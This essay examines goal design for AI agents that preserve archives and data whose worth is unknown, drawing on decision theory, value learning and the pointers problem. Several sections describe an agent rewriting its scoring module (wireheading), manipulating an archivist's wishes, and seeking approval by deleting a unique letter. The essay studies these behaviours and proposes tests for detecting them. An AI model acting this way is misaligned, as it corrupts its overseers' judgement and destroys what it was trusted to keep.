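# Stewardship goals for agents that cannot judge the worth of what they keep

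## What it means to keep something whose worth one cannot judge

A steward is an agent, human or artificial, that keeps objects on behalf of others. Archives, libraries, museums and data centres do this work professionally, and some of them now hand parts of it to AI systems. An object is anything the steward keeps, such as a document, a dataset, a physical sample or a running computer system. A principal is a person or body entitled to instruct the steward, such as the university that owns an archive. A beneficiary is anyone for whose sake the steward keeps the object, including people not yet born. Principals and beneficiaries often differ. For example, a university can order the deletion of a file, and the historian who would have needed it in 2090 has no say in the decision.

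Stewards often cannot tell what the objects they keep are worth. A stewardship goal directs an agent in this position to keep objects for whatever worth they have, or may come to have, to their beneficiaries. "Worth" here covers any good reason a beneficiary could have for wanting the object to exist, such as scientific evidence, a legal claim or affection.

A steward that cannot judge the worth of what it keeps has neither a price nor an opinion of its importance to go by. The owner of a bullion vault can use the price of gold to work out how much protection to buy, insure against the remaining risk, and replace stolen gold with other gold. A letter that nobody can read has no price to insure, and no other letter could replace it. A museum curator also works without prices, but has the training and authority to decide that one sketch matters more than another, and acts on that opinion. Stewardship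 also differs from holding as many objects as possible. An agent told to maximise the number of its files could fill its disks with duplicates or cut one long file into a thousand short ones, and it would have no reason to protect a unique item ahead of a copy.

Suppose a university puts an AI agent in charge of a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data and one old server. Much of the data is scanned letters in a script that nobody has learned to read. The rest is raw readings from scientific sensors, and for some years nobody wrote down the units or the calibration. The server has no documentation, the people who set it up have left, and other systems around the university may depend on it. All of this costs money to keep, and the university has told the agent to look after it sensibly.

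Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, has a vocabulary for the agent's problem. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. To get the expected utility of an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome if it takes the action, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

where a is the action and s runs over the outcomes. Say the agent thinks it 95% likely that nothing depends on the server, in which case switching it off saves electricity worth 1 unit. In the other 5% of cases the payroll system fails, at a cost of 100 units. Switching off then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−100) = −4.05. Leaving the server on scores 0, so the agent leaves it on. Had the failure cost only 10 units, switching off would have scored +0.45 and the agent would have pulled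 the plug. The agent can estimate the 5% from what it knows of the network. The 100 has to come from somebody who knows what the payroll is for.

The agent's knowledge of the network is part of its world model, its internal account of what exists and how it behaves. Some quantities in a world model are latent variables, which the agent infers and never directly observes. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem*, written about AI alignment, argues that human values depend mostly on latent variables. People care about trees and other people, which they infer from light and sound, and about the happiness of strangers they will never meet. The worth of an archived letter is latent in the same way. The university's agent can observe a file's size, date and number of downloads. It must infer the file's worth, if its world model represents worth at all, unless its goal only refers to worth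 as something fixed outside the agent (a pointer to value).

### Why a steward may be unable to assess worth

One obstacle to judging a thing's worth is that the evidence lies in the future. In 1975 the Soviet probes Venera 9 and 10 landed on Venus and sent back very low-quality photographs. Baker, Shah and colleagues write in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* that these ended up in "the dustbin of science history". For years most people could see them only as poor reproductions in books, Whitehouse (2004) reported for the BBC in *Reworked images reveal hot Venus*. Then Don Mitchell, an American computer researcher, came across the original digital data in a collection of old Russian files. About 28 years after the landings, he recalibrated the images and corrected them for blur, which brought out far more detail.

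The Venera 9 telemetry that Donald Mitchell worked from was only about 44 kilobytes, or roughly 115 by 512 pixels at 6 bits each, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *VENERA-9 image processing by Donald Mitchell*. He also needed the Russian calibration data, so somebody had kept that too. *Old Soviet Images of Venus Yield Fresh Surprises* reports that Yuri Gektin, who designed the cameras, helped him get the data for the later probes Venera 13 and 14. A steward in 1980 could have studied every pixel of the Venera 9 file and still judged it nearly worthless.

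Stories like this are a biased sample, because people rarely write about a file they kept for 28 years that was still useless. The Venera case shows that something can become valuable long after it was first stored, but not how often this happens.

Encrypted letters give a slightly better idea, at least for one class of object. In 1809 Napoleon had a coded letter written to one of his generals, giving the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. It lay ignored in an online academic archive until Carter Church, an AI engineer, decoded it in six hours with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, as the news agency AFP reported in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, told AFP in October 2026 that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. An archivist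 who threw out the ciphers that seemed hopeless in August could have lost letters that became readable within weeks. A decoded letter may still be dull, and Church himself remarked that historians have more important problems to solve.

The evidence needed to judge an item's worth can also be in somebody else's collection. CryptoCellar's *German Army Enigma Messages*, an online catalogue of wartime radio traffic, includes a message of 28 August 1941 that codebreakers could not read until 14 July 2026, after related messages from another radio station were found in the German federal archives. Studying the 1941 message more closely on its own would not have shown what could be learned from it.

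A steward may also lack the concepts needed to judge what it keeps. In the 12th century BC, astronomers of China's Shang dynasty inscribed observations of eclipses on animal bones and tortoise shells. About 3,200 years later, according to Baker and colleagues, researchers used these records and one from 1302 BC to calculate that the Earth's rotation, treated as a clock, had built up an error of just over seven hours. From that figure they derived a value for the viscosity of the Earth's mantle, which is still rebounding from the weight of the glaciers.

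The keeper of the Venera file could at least have said that a sharper picture would make it valuable. The Shang astronomers could not have asked about the viscosity of the mantle, because they had no notion of a mantle. In expected utility terms, the Venera keeper had the right outcome on the list but did not know its probability, while the Shang keeper's list lacked the outcome, and estimating probabilities more carefully would not have added it. *The Pointers Problem* gives the similar example of genetic engineering, which might not fit a premodern thinker's world model at all. Asking such a person to rank actions that involve it would get no useful answer.

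In other cases the judgement belongs to someone else, however much the steward knows. Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, holds organisational records going back to 1865 that have the legal status of public records. *Can AI appraise Te Papa's public records?* (Watkins and Twist, 2026) explains that staff must match each class of record to legal schedules that the national archives issue or approve. The match determines whether the museum keeps, transfers or destroys the records. A visiting scholar with a well-founded opinion about one of these files would still have no authority to act on it.

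Finally, there may be too many objects to examine. Baker and colleagues describe a large IT company that closed a research laboratory, copied its projects to tape and sent the tapes to another site. Few people knew about the tapes, and nobody documented their contents. When researchers later wanted some of the data, nobody could tell what was on which tape, and there was too much data to rebuild an index. Government archives have the same problem with e-mail and office files. In *Sifting the Digital Heap* (2026), a study from Loughborough and Oxford universities, interviewees said repeatedly that the volume of such records now exceeds what people can process.

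### If the agent can read everything

Some may object that all this is out of date, because AI agents can read every item in a collection and can therefore judge every item.

The premise is close to true. Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The American Medical Directory Panel*, transcribed old directories of American physicians by machine for about €0.03 a page in direct charges, compared with €14.70 by hand. The open-source toolkit *olmOCR* converts a million PDF pages into plain text for 176 US dollars. An uncompressed archival scan is very roughly 100 megabytes, so the university's petabyte would hold about ten million pages if it held only scans. At the physicians' directory rates, transcribing them would cost €147 million by hand or €300,000 by machine. At the toolkit's rate, it would cost under 2,000 dollars. A project to transcribe Hebrew manuscripts also covers ten million pages,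 and its leader told AFP that no human being could process so much.

These prices are for scripts that the software can already read. For the medieval court records in *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026), no off-the-shelf model produced a useful transcription. The researchers trained their own, which got 21% of words wrong. A simple language model reduced that to 18%, and correction by Google's Gemini 3 Pro reduced it to 12%. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study using historical documents from Uruguay, some of them from human rights investigations, raises concern about a different kind of error. Models that read page images can produce fluent text that the page does not fully support. For a steward this is worse than a garbled word, because nothing in the transcript alerts the reader to it. Stronger models released since both tests have probably reduced these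 errors. The sheer number of items is mostly no longer a reason for ignorance, at least when software can read the script.

Te Papa's staff have also tried using software for the judging itself, by sorting 32,000 records into the classes of the legal schedules. A word-matching script failed, partly because the same word could mean different things; a "donation", for example, could be money or an addition to the collection. The staff then consulted the museum's curator of Māori knowledge, withheld some fields, such as provenance notes and the names of associated people, and asked an OpenAI model to pick the best class for each record and give its confidence level and reasoning. At first the model returned classes that did not exist. After the staff flattened the schedules into a simple table and added hints and automatic checks, it succeeded about 75% of the time. Processing a thousand records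 took 3.5 hours and cost about 12 New Zealand dollars. At that rate the whole set would have taken under five days and cost less than 400 dollars, but the museum decided not to go ahead.

One of the two staff members told a reader that "success" meant only a plausible class that a human appraiser could also have reasonably chosen. Most failures were defensible on paper too. Two classes might fit a record about equally well, but Te Papa would keep the record under one and send it to the national archives under the other, with different consequences for the researchers and institutions that use it. The museum is also investigating the colonial provenance of its collections, so some records may matter more than their short descriptions suggest. Checking the model's answers also took a lot of time.

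A better model or fuller descriptions would fix part of this. A new human employee with the same vague catalogue entries would have made some of the same mistakes. But more capability does not by itself give an agent the authority to decide where a public record should go. Watkins and Twist also held that judgement and responsibility must stay with people, and the University of Virginia Library's *Archives and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise says that AI must supplement human decision-making and never supplant it. A library's declaration that machines cannot replace librarians is weak evidence about what machines can do, but much better evidence about who has the authority to decide in that library.

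An AI agent has a real but limited advantage over any single archivist because it knows far more concepts. If somebody showed it the Shang eclipse records today, it would probably think of the Earth's rotation at once, because the physics now exists. But it may know as little about a use that somebody will discover in 2150 as the Shang astronomers knew about the mantle.

No reader, however fast, can consult evidence that does not exist yet. The historian Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, lists the conditions under which current models can be expected to solve historical problems. He thinks the most important is that people can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution. Ciphers usually meet this condition, because a wrong key yields gibberish. The judgment that a letter will never matter to anyone does not meet it, and a steward who deletes the letter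 on that basis also destroys evidence that might have proved the judgment wrong.

Breen also describes a book whose worth remained an open question after a thorough reading. The Elizabethan occultist John Dee and his medium Edward Kelley wrote it down in what Dee took to be the language of angels. Breen had GPT-6 Astra analyse the book, and the model concluded that it contains no code and consists almost entirely of nonsense syllables. The model also compared the repetitions in the text with Dee's diary, and concluded that Kelley had repeated himself more and more after a certain date. A historian can therefore use the book as evidence about Kelley even if it contains no message, a use that a steward who equated worth with content might miss.

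Mass reading can still help a steward. *Sifting the Digital Heap* cites John Sheridan of the UK's National Archives, who expects good archival systems to work like a series of sieves, with simple tools first and language models later, so that experts see the more valuable material. This saves reviewers a great deal of time, and a wrong ranking does little lasting harm while the low-ranked files stay on the disk. If the agent deletes them, it judges their worth after all. It also gives up what economists call quasi-option value, the extra worth of a choice that one can still reverse when new information arrives. Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that such information about unread letters can arrive suddenly.

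Being able to read a lot with little effort would help the university's agent more with some items than with others. It could compare the letters with every known script and might decipher them, though Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because too little related material is available, and an unknown script could remain undeciphered for the same reason. It could guess some of the missing units in the sensor data, since outdoor temperatures near 280 are more likely to be in kelvin than in Celsius. The server is harder to assess, because a month of network logs would miss a job that runs once a year. Even if the agent found that a single small laboratory relies on the server, it would still have to ask the university whether that laboratory's work may stop.

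## Goals that point to value and goals that contain it

The university wants its agent to keep whatever is worth keeping. The agent's goal could contain a built-in value model, which specifies the features that make an object worth keeping. For example, the goal might be to keep files that are old, handwritten and the only copy. Alternatively, the goal could be a pointer to value, which directs the agent to serve whatever worth the objects have for their beneficiaries without specifying what that worth is.

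The distinction between using a word and mentioning it helps show how a goal that points to value can end up pointing to the wrong thing. "Rome is old" uses the word "Rome" to talk about a city, while "'Rome' has four letters" only mentions the word. A goal can likewise use a standard of worth or merely mention it.

Suppose the university gives its agent a scoring module, a program that takes a description of the collection and returns a number for how well the collection is doing. The agent could try to maximise whatever the module outputs, or it could use the module's present function to score each possible future and choose the best one. As long as nobody can change the module, both goals lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the agent then finds a way to rewrite the module so that it always returns 1,000,000, when careful work on the collection would score 70. An agent that maximises the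 output rewrites the module and lets the letters rot. An agent that uses the present function gives a future with a rewritten module and rotten letters a score of perhaps 5, so it continues to care for the collection.

Wireheading means getting a high score by interfering with the scoring. Judging futures by the function now in the module solves what alignment researchers call the easy problem of wireheading. It also helps against a related trick, in which the agent leaves the module alone and puts a photograph of healthy shelves in front of its cameras. An agent that scores the futures in its world model, rather than its camera images, gains nothing from this trick because the model distinguishes the photograph from the shelves. But this protection is only as good as the world model, which will have gaps.

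The problem is hard when nobody can write the function down. The worth of the unread letters depends on people, so the agent has to learn it from them, but it can also influence them. It could satisfy the university's archivist by looking after the letters for decades, or much more quickly by persuading her that they are worthless.

Replacing the archivist with an imaginary adviser does not entirely remove the difficulty. Suppose the goal is to do what a panel of ideal historians with unlimited time would recommend. No such panel exists, so the agent has to work out what it would recommend. If the historians would simulate the archive to advise on it, their simulation would contain a copy of the agent. The agent's choices would then affect the advice it is supposed to follow, and it might steer the panel towards advice that is easy to follow.

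### Learning a goal while acting on it

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed a rule for agents that do not know their own utility function. The agent has several candidate utility functions and gives each a probability, which it revises as it observes more. As the online essay *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent then goes through the possible future histories, and rates each one by the probabilities that it would give the candidates if that history came to pass:

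V(a) = Σ P(h | a) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]

where a is the action, h runs over histories of everything the agent does and observes, and U runs over the candidate utility functions.

The essay's example is a drone that delivers a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work. The drone can check which before it delivers. Suppose a sandwich in the right place is worth 10 units, a sandwich in the wrong place is worth nothing, and checking subtracts 1 unit. If the drone flies to either place without checking, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it checks first, it always delivers to the right place and scores 10 − 1 = 9. So it checks, and it would do so as long as checking subtracted less than 5 units.

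A drone that rated every future by its present half-and-half mixture of goals would never check where the customer is. By that mixture, a sandwich is worth 5 at home and 5 at work, so knowing the customer's location would not raise the drone's score, and checking would lower it to 4.

The same arithmetic gives the university's agent a reason to show the letters to a specialist in old scripts before it decides how much to spend on them. An agent with a fixed list of valuable features might also consult her to find out which letters have those features, but nothing she says could persuade it that the list is wrong.

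Dewey's rule is safe only if the agent treats worth as a fact it can learn but cannot choose. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the university wants the letters kept and that it wants the shelf cleared. Fulfilling the wish is worth 10 units in either case, and keeping the letters subtracts 2. If the agent asks the archivist, it expects 0.5 × (10 − 2) + 0.5 × 10 = 9. Now suppose the designers defined the university's wish as whatever the archivist said last. The agent can talk her into wanting a clear shelf, which subtracts only 0.1 for the effort. That scores 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, so the agent persuades her instead of asking. If the agent instead treats her words as evidence of what the university wants, it learns nothing from an answer it talked her into giving. It still thinks the two wishes equally likely, so persuading her and clearing the shelf scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, which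 is worse than the 9 it expects from asking honestly.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies agents that manipulate how they acquire their values. Armstrong solves the problem completely for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but adds that this requirement may be too restrictive because nobody yet knew how to build general agents of that kind.

Real computers would also have to approximate the rule, since no agent can go through every history to the end of time. Suppose the university's agent looks ten years ahead. In 2026 it cares about results up to 2036. In 2027 it will start to care about 2037 as well, but in 2026 it regards anything spent on 2037 as a waste. It therefore has a reason to restrict its own later choices, for instance by signing a storage contract that nobody can extend past 2036. *Value learners & wireheading* describes this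 self-sabotage as a common result of simple approximations. Such behavior would be a serious defect in an agent that keeps letters for a historian in 2090.

The same essay suggests testing a design for manipulation by asking whether the agent's expected utility would rise if it pressed a magic button that rewrites human brains. If it would, the design has a problem, even if the agent's only job is to pick out handwritten nines. One repair is to have the agent predict changes to its goal with a model that leaves out its own influence on them. The model doesn't have to be accurate, but somebody has to decide which influences to leave out, and that is not obvious. For example, if the agent shows the archivist its translation of a letter, she may change her mind about the whole collection, and she would be glad that she did.

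Another repair is to have the agent serve the archivist's current wishes, before it has had a chance to influence them. The agent then changes course whenever she does, so it is as inconsistent as she is. It could instead serve the wishes she had on the day it started work, which is steadier, but it might then resist if the university learned something new about the letters and wanted to treat them differently.

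### The pointers problem

The candidate utility functions so far have been about things like sandwiches and shelves, which the agent can find in the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that most human values are harder to locate. He starts with an idealised person who chooses the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X) | a], where X stands for all the variables in her world model. Most of these variables are latent. An AI meant to help her can observe her actions, but has no direct access to the world model that u depends on.

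Suppose a historian hopes to read the university's letters one day. Her world model includes the people who wrote them, who may have quarrelled over land and may have lied about it. The agent's world model may include ink, page sizes and the frequency of each sign. To serve her, the agent has to know what in its own model, if anything, corresponds to the quarrel. Looking at the pages more closely may not be enough, because an honest letter and a dishonest one can look the same. Wentworth makes this point using the example of a smiling face, which may or may not belong to a happy person.

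The historian also cares about the true state of these things, not her own estimate of it. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is taking place, but few of the pictures show it, so people rank that world about as high as the others. They rank a world low only when the pictures show news reports of mass graves. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

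The same could happen in an archive. Suppose the agent shows the historian the catalogues of two future collections. Both list 40,000 letters, but in one collection the ink has faded from 4,000 of them. The catalogues do not record the condition of the ink, so she ranks the collections equally. The agent learns that she dislikes gaps in catalogues. If it asked her to rank its possible actions instead, she would have to predict how a century of each storage method would affect the paper.

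People can value things they never think about, because for most decisions they only need to know what their own actions would change. A descendant of one of the letter writers may care a great deal about her family's history and not know that the letters exist. Nothing she has done depended on them, so a complete record of her behaviour would not show what they are worth to her.

Finally, some variables may refer to nothing. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, and merely believing that they are would not satisfy her, but there are no ghosts. Suppose the university keeps the letters because it takes them for the correspondence of a royal court, and the agent discovers that there was no court and that the pages are a pupil's writing exercises. This is awkward but manageable, because the university's other reasons for keeping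 old documents still apply.

The problem is harder when people's other values depend on something missing from the agent's world model. Suppose a village deposited the letters because it believes that the ancestors who wrote them are at peace only while the letters stay together, and its ideas about honesty and family duty rest on keeping the ancestors at peace. The agent's predictions may be wrong if it plans with the villagers' world model, but if it plans with its own, the thing they care about most is undefined. It could predict how the villagers would react if they stopped believing in the ancestors, but they might not trust that reaction themselves, and might want time and help to think it through. Their behaviour also leaves it unclear whether they keep the letters together for the ancestors, out of custom, or because they enjoy the annual visit. A steward has an advantage over an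 agent with more ambitious tasks, since it can often keep the letters together while the question stays open.

Many latent variables correspond to something in the world. Wentworth thinks that even an alien would notice the pattern people call "tree", because examining one tree helps to predict what the next will be like. The script of the letters is probably such a pattern, since its signs recur in regular combinations, but it is much less clear that "worth keeping" is one.

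### Learning, translation and manipulation

The pointers problem overlaps with several neighbouring problems, and a solution to one of them may do nothing for the others.

The agent would have trouble learning what the archivist values even if they shared every concept. If she keeps the letters when storage is free, they may be precious to her, or she may just dislike the paperwork for disposing of them. Decision theorists can prove that a person's choices determine her utility function, but usually only if she chooses among far more options than anyone ever faces, many of them nonsensical. Preferring simple explanations does not settle the matter, because someone who wants to keep the letters and acts sensibly behaves exactly like someone who wants to destroy them and always picks the worst means to that end. The two descriptions are about equally long. People still infer one another's values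 fairly well, presumably because they start from the right assumptions, and an agent would need those assumptions too. The archivist also lacks the time to work out her own view of every letter, so the agent needs some account of what it would mean for her to judge them better than she does now.

Translation is a separate difficulty, which arises when the agent's world model has no variable for the thing that people care about. Many psychologists believe that the symptoms of depression, such as sleeplessness and low mood, reinforce one another and have no single hidden cause, although people talk about depression as one condition that causes them. An AI might model all the links between these symptoms in detail without having a variable for depression, even though its users want it to cure depression. Historical significance may be similar. The agent could predict who will cite a letter,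 which other letters it explains and how rare it is, without having anything in its model that corresponds to significance.

When there is such a gap, people should have good reason, by their own lights, to believe that the agent's estimates follow the truth. This differs from wanting its estimates to agree with theirs, which it could achieve by fooling them. The agent should not respond to the gap by persuading people that the depression is cured or that the significant letters are safe, or by falling back on a cruder model and doing its job badly. People already trust others whose thinking they don't fully follow. Somebody who knows little about depression can reasonably trust a distinguished psychiatrist's diagnosis over her own, even if the psychiatrist thinks about the illness in terms she does not share.

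Manipulation would remain a problem even if the agent had learned and translated everything perfectly. An agent that knows exactly what the archivist wants, in her own terms, is also well placed to make her want something easier to provide. Preventing this requires a goal that gives the agent nothing to gain from changing her mind, rather than better concepts.

### Whether models share human concepts

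How hard translation is in practice depends on how much AI models' concepts differ from people's. Researchers have begun to measure this difference, but ordinary test scores are a poor guide to it, because exams for people are designed to catch human mistakes. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's good marks show understanding only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways people do. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026), which compares neural networks with children, suggests that two learners can succeed equally often for different reasons, so it is more informative to check whether the same changes to a task help or hinder both. An agent that agrees with archivists about 95% of files may therefore still be choosing what to keep for reasons no archivist would give.

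A model may answer "Is a car a vehicle?" from patterns in its training data, so stranger questions can be more revealing. In *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026) also asked models questions like "Is an olive a vehicle?" and compared their answers with people's. Surprisingly, models counted "words" as vehicles or clothing, and classed things from other categories as weapons. The researchers showed that such mismatches can lead to problematic behaviour in later tasks.

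Worth is more abstract than vehicles. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) used an exercise from cognitive science, asking 21 models to list what comes to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four kinds (sensory and motor, emotional, social, and purely verbal) and checked whether each kind came up for the same words as it does with people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they estimated that two groups of people would score about 0.97 with each other, while the best model scored about 0.38 with people. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people do, and they resembled one another more than they resembled people. Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but stronger models in the study were not reliably closer to people.

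The models did much better when the researchers asked them more directly, by having them rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions. The best model came within about 0.1 of the human figure, and larger models did better than small ones. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have much of the relevant knowledge but, when answering freely, do not draw on it as people do. A university would therefore probably learn more by asking its agent how much a bundle of letters might matter to a grieving family than by asking what is notable about the bundle.

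Models also have a narrower range of answers than people do. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one example of each of various categories. In the 14 categories with full human data, the models' most popular answer took 75% of their votes, while people's most popular answer took 34% of theirs. Models and people had the same favourite in only 5 of the 14, although 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that some person had given. This narrow range is a drawback in a steward, because an archive is full of things that matter to only a few people. Consulting ten models would also bring in far fewer than ten points of view.

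There is little theory on whether an agent's concept of worth would match anyone else's. Wentworth and a collaborator are developing a mathematical account of when different minds will form the same concepts. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, criticizes them for illustrating it mostly with gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely with anything like friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes a starter list of examples, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. One reader doubted that even "chair" would fit the theory, because rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Things worth keeping are a more extreme case, because a letter, a server and a set of temperature readings belong together only in that somebody might want them.

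### The argument for a pointer

The case for giving a steward a pointer to value has five premises:

1. The steward cannot tell which features make its objects worth keeping, and its designers cannot tell either.
2. A built-in value model protects only the features that the designers put into it.
3. The worth of an object depends on what its beneficiaries care about, including uses that nobody has thought of yet.
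4. With a pointer, new evidence about worth changes what the steward does, and nobody has to rebuild it.
5. A steward can act sensibly on a pointer before it knows what the worth is.

If all of these are true, the steward should have a pointer.

The claim about the designers' ignorance is true of the letters but not of everything in the archive. A meteorologist could write a good list for the sensor data, with units, calibration and time stamps near the top, and an agent with that list would do most of what she wanted. But lists can omit what later turns out to matter. No list from the 12th century BC would have mentioned the viscosity of the Earth's mantle, and an agent following a list from 1980 that favoured sharp pictures would have discarded the Venera 9 file. By Goodhart's law, a measure tends to fail once somebody optimises for it, so a nearly right list can become a bad guide for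 a capable agent.

An agent can act on a goal without knowing its content. In a familiar thought experiment, somebody writes down a set of values, seals the paper in an envelope, and directs an agent to realise those values. Without opening the envelope, the agent can keep it safe, look for evidence of what is inside, and avoid actions that most of the likely contents would forbid. A steward whose goal only points to value is in much the same position. It can avoid burning the letters, which would be bad on almost any account of their worth, and it can take good photographs of them, which would be bad on very few.

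The argument leaves out two problems. A pointer has to specify whose wishes count, and a university, its readers and their grandchildren may want different things. It also has to keep pointing to worth and not drift to something related, such as the archivist's opinion. The best-developed case against pointers focuses on that drift.

### The child who wants a good evaluation

Suppose a mother who wants her son to take school seriously could choose what he cares about. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. If he cares about her evaluation, he can benefit from her mistakes. For example, if she judges by the light under his door, he can leave the lamp on and go to sleep. If he cares about hard work itself, fooling her does nothing for him. When his friends start talking about the video game Fortnite before a maths lesson, he realises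 that it will distract him in class, so he makes an excuse and walks off, whether or not his mother will ever hear about it.

The case for instilling values directly counts heavily against any agent whose goal is to get the highest evaluation, because such an agent in effect searches for plans that the evaluator overrates. Even if the evaluator were an imaginary Albert Einstein, the agent would still prefer plans that Einstein would like by mistake. A wide search makes this worse. If the archivist badly overrates one plan in a thousand, an agent that considers three plans has a 0.3% chance of finding one of these. An agent that considers 10,000 plans will find about ten, and because it picks the plan with the highest rating, it will very probably pick one of them.

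However, the agent has to get its values somehow. The mother cannot simply choose what her son cares about. She can praise some of the things he does, but if she praises the wrong ones, he may learn the wrong value. He might come to love a challenge, for example, and get worse grades as he signs up for harder courses. Similarly, developers who want an AI to make diamonds may mistakenly reward it for holding up a picture of diamonds, and end up with an AI that values pictures. Critics of the direct approach conclude that both designs face the same difficulty, that people cannot reliably evaluate what a capable agent does. Reliable evaluation would give them an evaluator the agent could not fool, and without it they will also instil the wrong values.

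Even an AI that values diamonds will have to work out what it values. If it finds a cheaper process that leaves some impurities in the stones, it has to decide how impure a diamond can be before it is something else. Defenders of direct values answer that this AI at least wants to get the answer right, since a mistake would leave it with fewer diamonds, whereas an agent that seeks good evaluations is happy with a mistake in its favour. They also point out that values need not be perfect, since people love their mothers for decades without an exact definition of love. They argue that both designs require the agent to acquire the intended goal, but the evaluation design also requires an evaluator that is very hard to fool. Critics doubt that this makes the direct approach more promising, since solving one of these problems may largely solve the other. But they accept that an evaluator might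 have to be much closer to perfect than the feedback that instils a value.

The comparison between the two boys doesn't fully fit a steward, because the mother knows what hard work is, while nobody knows what makes letters in an unread script worth keeping. Nobody can therefore train an agent to care about exactly that, and any value they instilled would be a guess. An evaluator can at least tell the agent that she does not yet know whether the letters or the sensor readings matter more, and that the best plan is one that helps her find out.

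The objection to seeking evaluations is sound, and it affects how the university should word the pointer. In the shelf example, the agent that took the archivist's last word as the definition of its goal manipulated her, while the agent that took her word as evidence did not. So the goal should refer to the letters' worth to their beneficiaries, and the agent should treat evaluations as evidence of that worth. The university can use a pointer and still instill some values directly. It could train its agent to be truthful and to handle fragile things gently, since people can check both fairly well. A boy who values helping others combines the two approaches, because the wish to help is his own but what counts as help depends on the person he is helping.

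### Training for a pointer and getting a list

Training may not produce the goal the designers intended. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs through a course to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, an agent that has learned to get the coin and an agent that has learned to run to the right will play identically until someone moves the coin.

Suppose developers train the university's agent by rewarding it whenever it makes the same decision as the archivists of 2026. They hope it will learn to serve whatever is worth keeping. It may instead learn a particular weighting of age, legibility, signatures and a couple of hundred other features, with extra weight for local railways because one of the archivists likes them. Either goal would earn the same rewards, so the developers could aim for a pointer and get a built-in value model without knowing it.

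It is hard to say which outcome is more likely. A pointer is simpler than a list of two hundred weights, so the pointer is favoured if training tends towards simple goals. But the agent will probably learn to recognise old and signed documents long before it has a good idea of what archivists want, so the list is favoured if goals form around the concepts the agent learns first. Researchers disagree about how much the order of learning matters in neural networks. If it matters a lot, developers could try to teach the agent early that its task is to find out what people value, so that later mistakes are easier to correct.

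A third possibility is that the agent learns to seek the reward itself. This is not inevitable, because reward strengthens whatever thinking came before it, and an agent rewarded for good archive work may come to care about archives. But if an agent starts to model the people who give the rewards and aim for their approval, further rewards will not correct it, because it will predict what they approve of at least as well as an agent that cares about the letters.

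Developers could look for situations in which these goals lead to different actions. They might tell the agent, credibly, that archivists now prize the household accounts they used to throw away, and see whether it starts to keep them without further training. An agent that has learned a list would probably carry on as before. An agent that wants approval would pass this test, so developers need a second one to detect it. They could have the archivists mark the only copy of a letter as a duplicate, when the agent can see the mistake and the archivists apparently cannot. An agent that wants approval can delete the letter and collect its reward, while an agent that cares about the letter's worth should tell the archivists about the mistake.

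## What must survive for an object to count as preserved

Suppose the goal of the university's agent is the one its designers hoped for, which is to keep the collection for whatever it is worth to its beneficiaries. The agent still needs a criterion for what counts as keeping something. If it converts an old file to a modern format and deletes the original, it may have saved the document or destroyed it, depending on what people wanted the document for.

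A steward of digital objects might try to keep the bits, which are the ones and zeros on the disk. It might try to keep the ability to render them as something a person can see, hear or operate. It might also try to keep the information a reader gets from the result, and the object's links to its origin and to other objects.

A digital object's bits, its readability, its meaning and its context can each survive when another is lost. A word-processor file from 1988 may be intact when no working program can open it. A table of sensor readings may open correctly, but readers can't interpret it if nobody knows whether the column headed "T2" holds temperatures or times. If a clerk retypes a report from a failing disk, the new file has few of the old bits, but a reader learns the same things from it. A scanned letter can be legible, but if nobody has recorded which bundle it came from, a historian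 cannot tell which letter it answers.

Converting a spreadsheet to an image can preserve its figures but lose the evidence of how they were calculated. Suppose a city's spreadsheet lists the rainfall for each month of a year and gives the monthly average as 50 mm. The correct average is 55 mm, but the formula leaves out December, when 110 mm fell. An archivist converts the spreadsheet to a page image because images are easier to keep readable. A careful reader can still work out from the twelve monthly figures that the average is wrong, but without the formulas can't tell whether one stopped a row short or somebody typed the number in by hand. Someone who wants to know how wet the year was has lost almost nothing, but an investigator asking why the city built its drains too small has lost the best piece of evidence.

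### The OAIS model

Most digital archives discuss preservation using the vocabulary of the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), a reference model that sets out definitions and duties for archives but does not prescribe software. Dublin Core's *Open Archival Information System* traces it to the early 1990s, when space agencies recognised that they faced the same problems with their mission data as libraries and archives. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS) wrote the third and current edition, ISO 14721:2025 (ISO's *Space Data System Practices*).

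In OAIS, data become information only when somebody interprets them using representation information. For a weather record, this might be a note that the bits stand for numbers and the numbers for degrees Celsius. For an astronomical image in the FITS format, it might be the FITS standard and a dictionary of the file's keywords. An archive also keeps provenance information (where the object came from, who has held it and what they changed), context information (why somebody made it and how it relates to other objects), and checksums for fixity checks.

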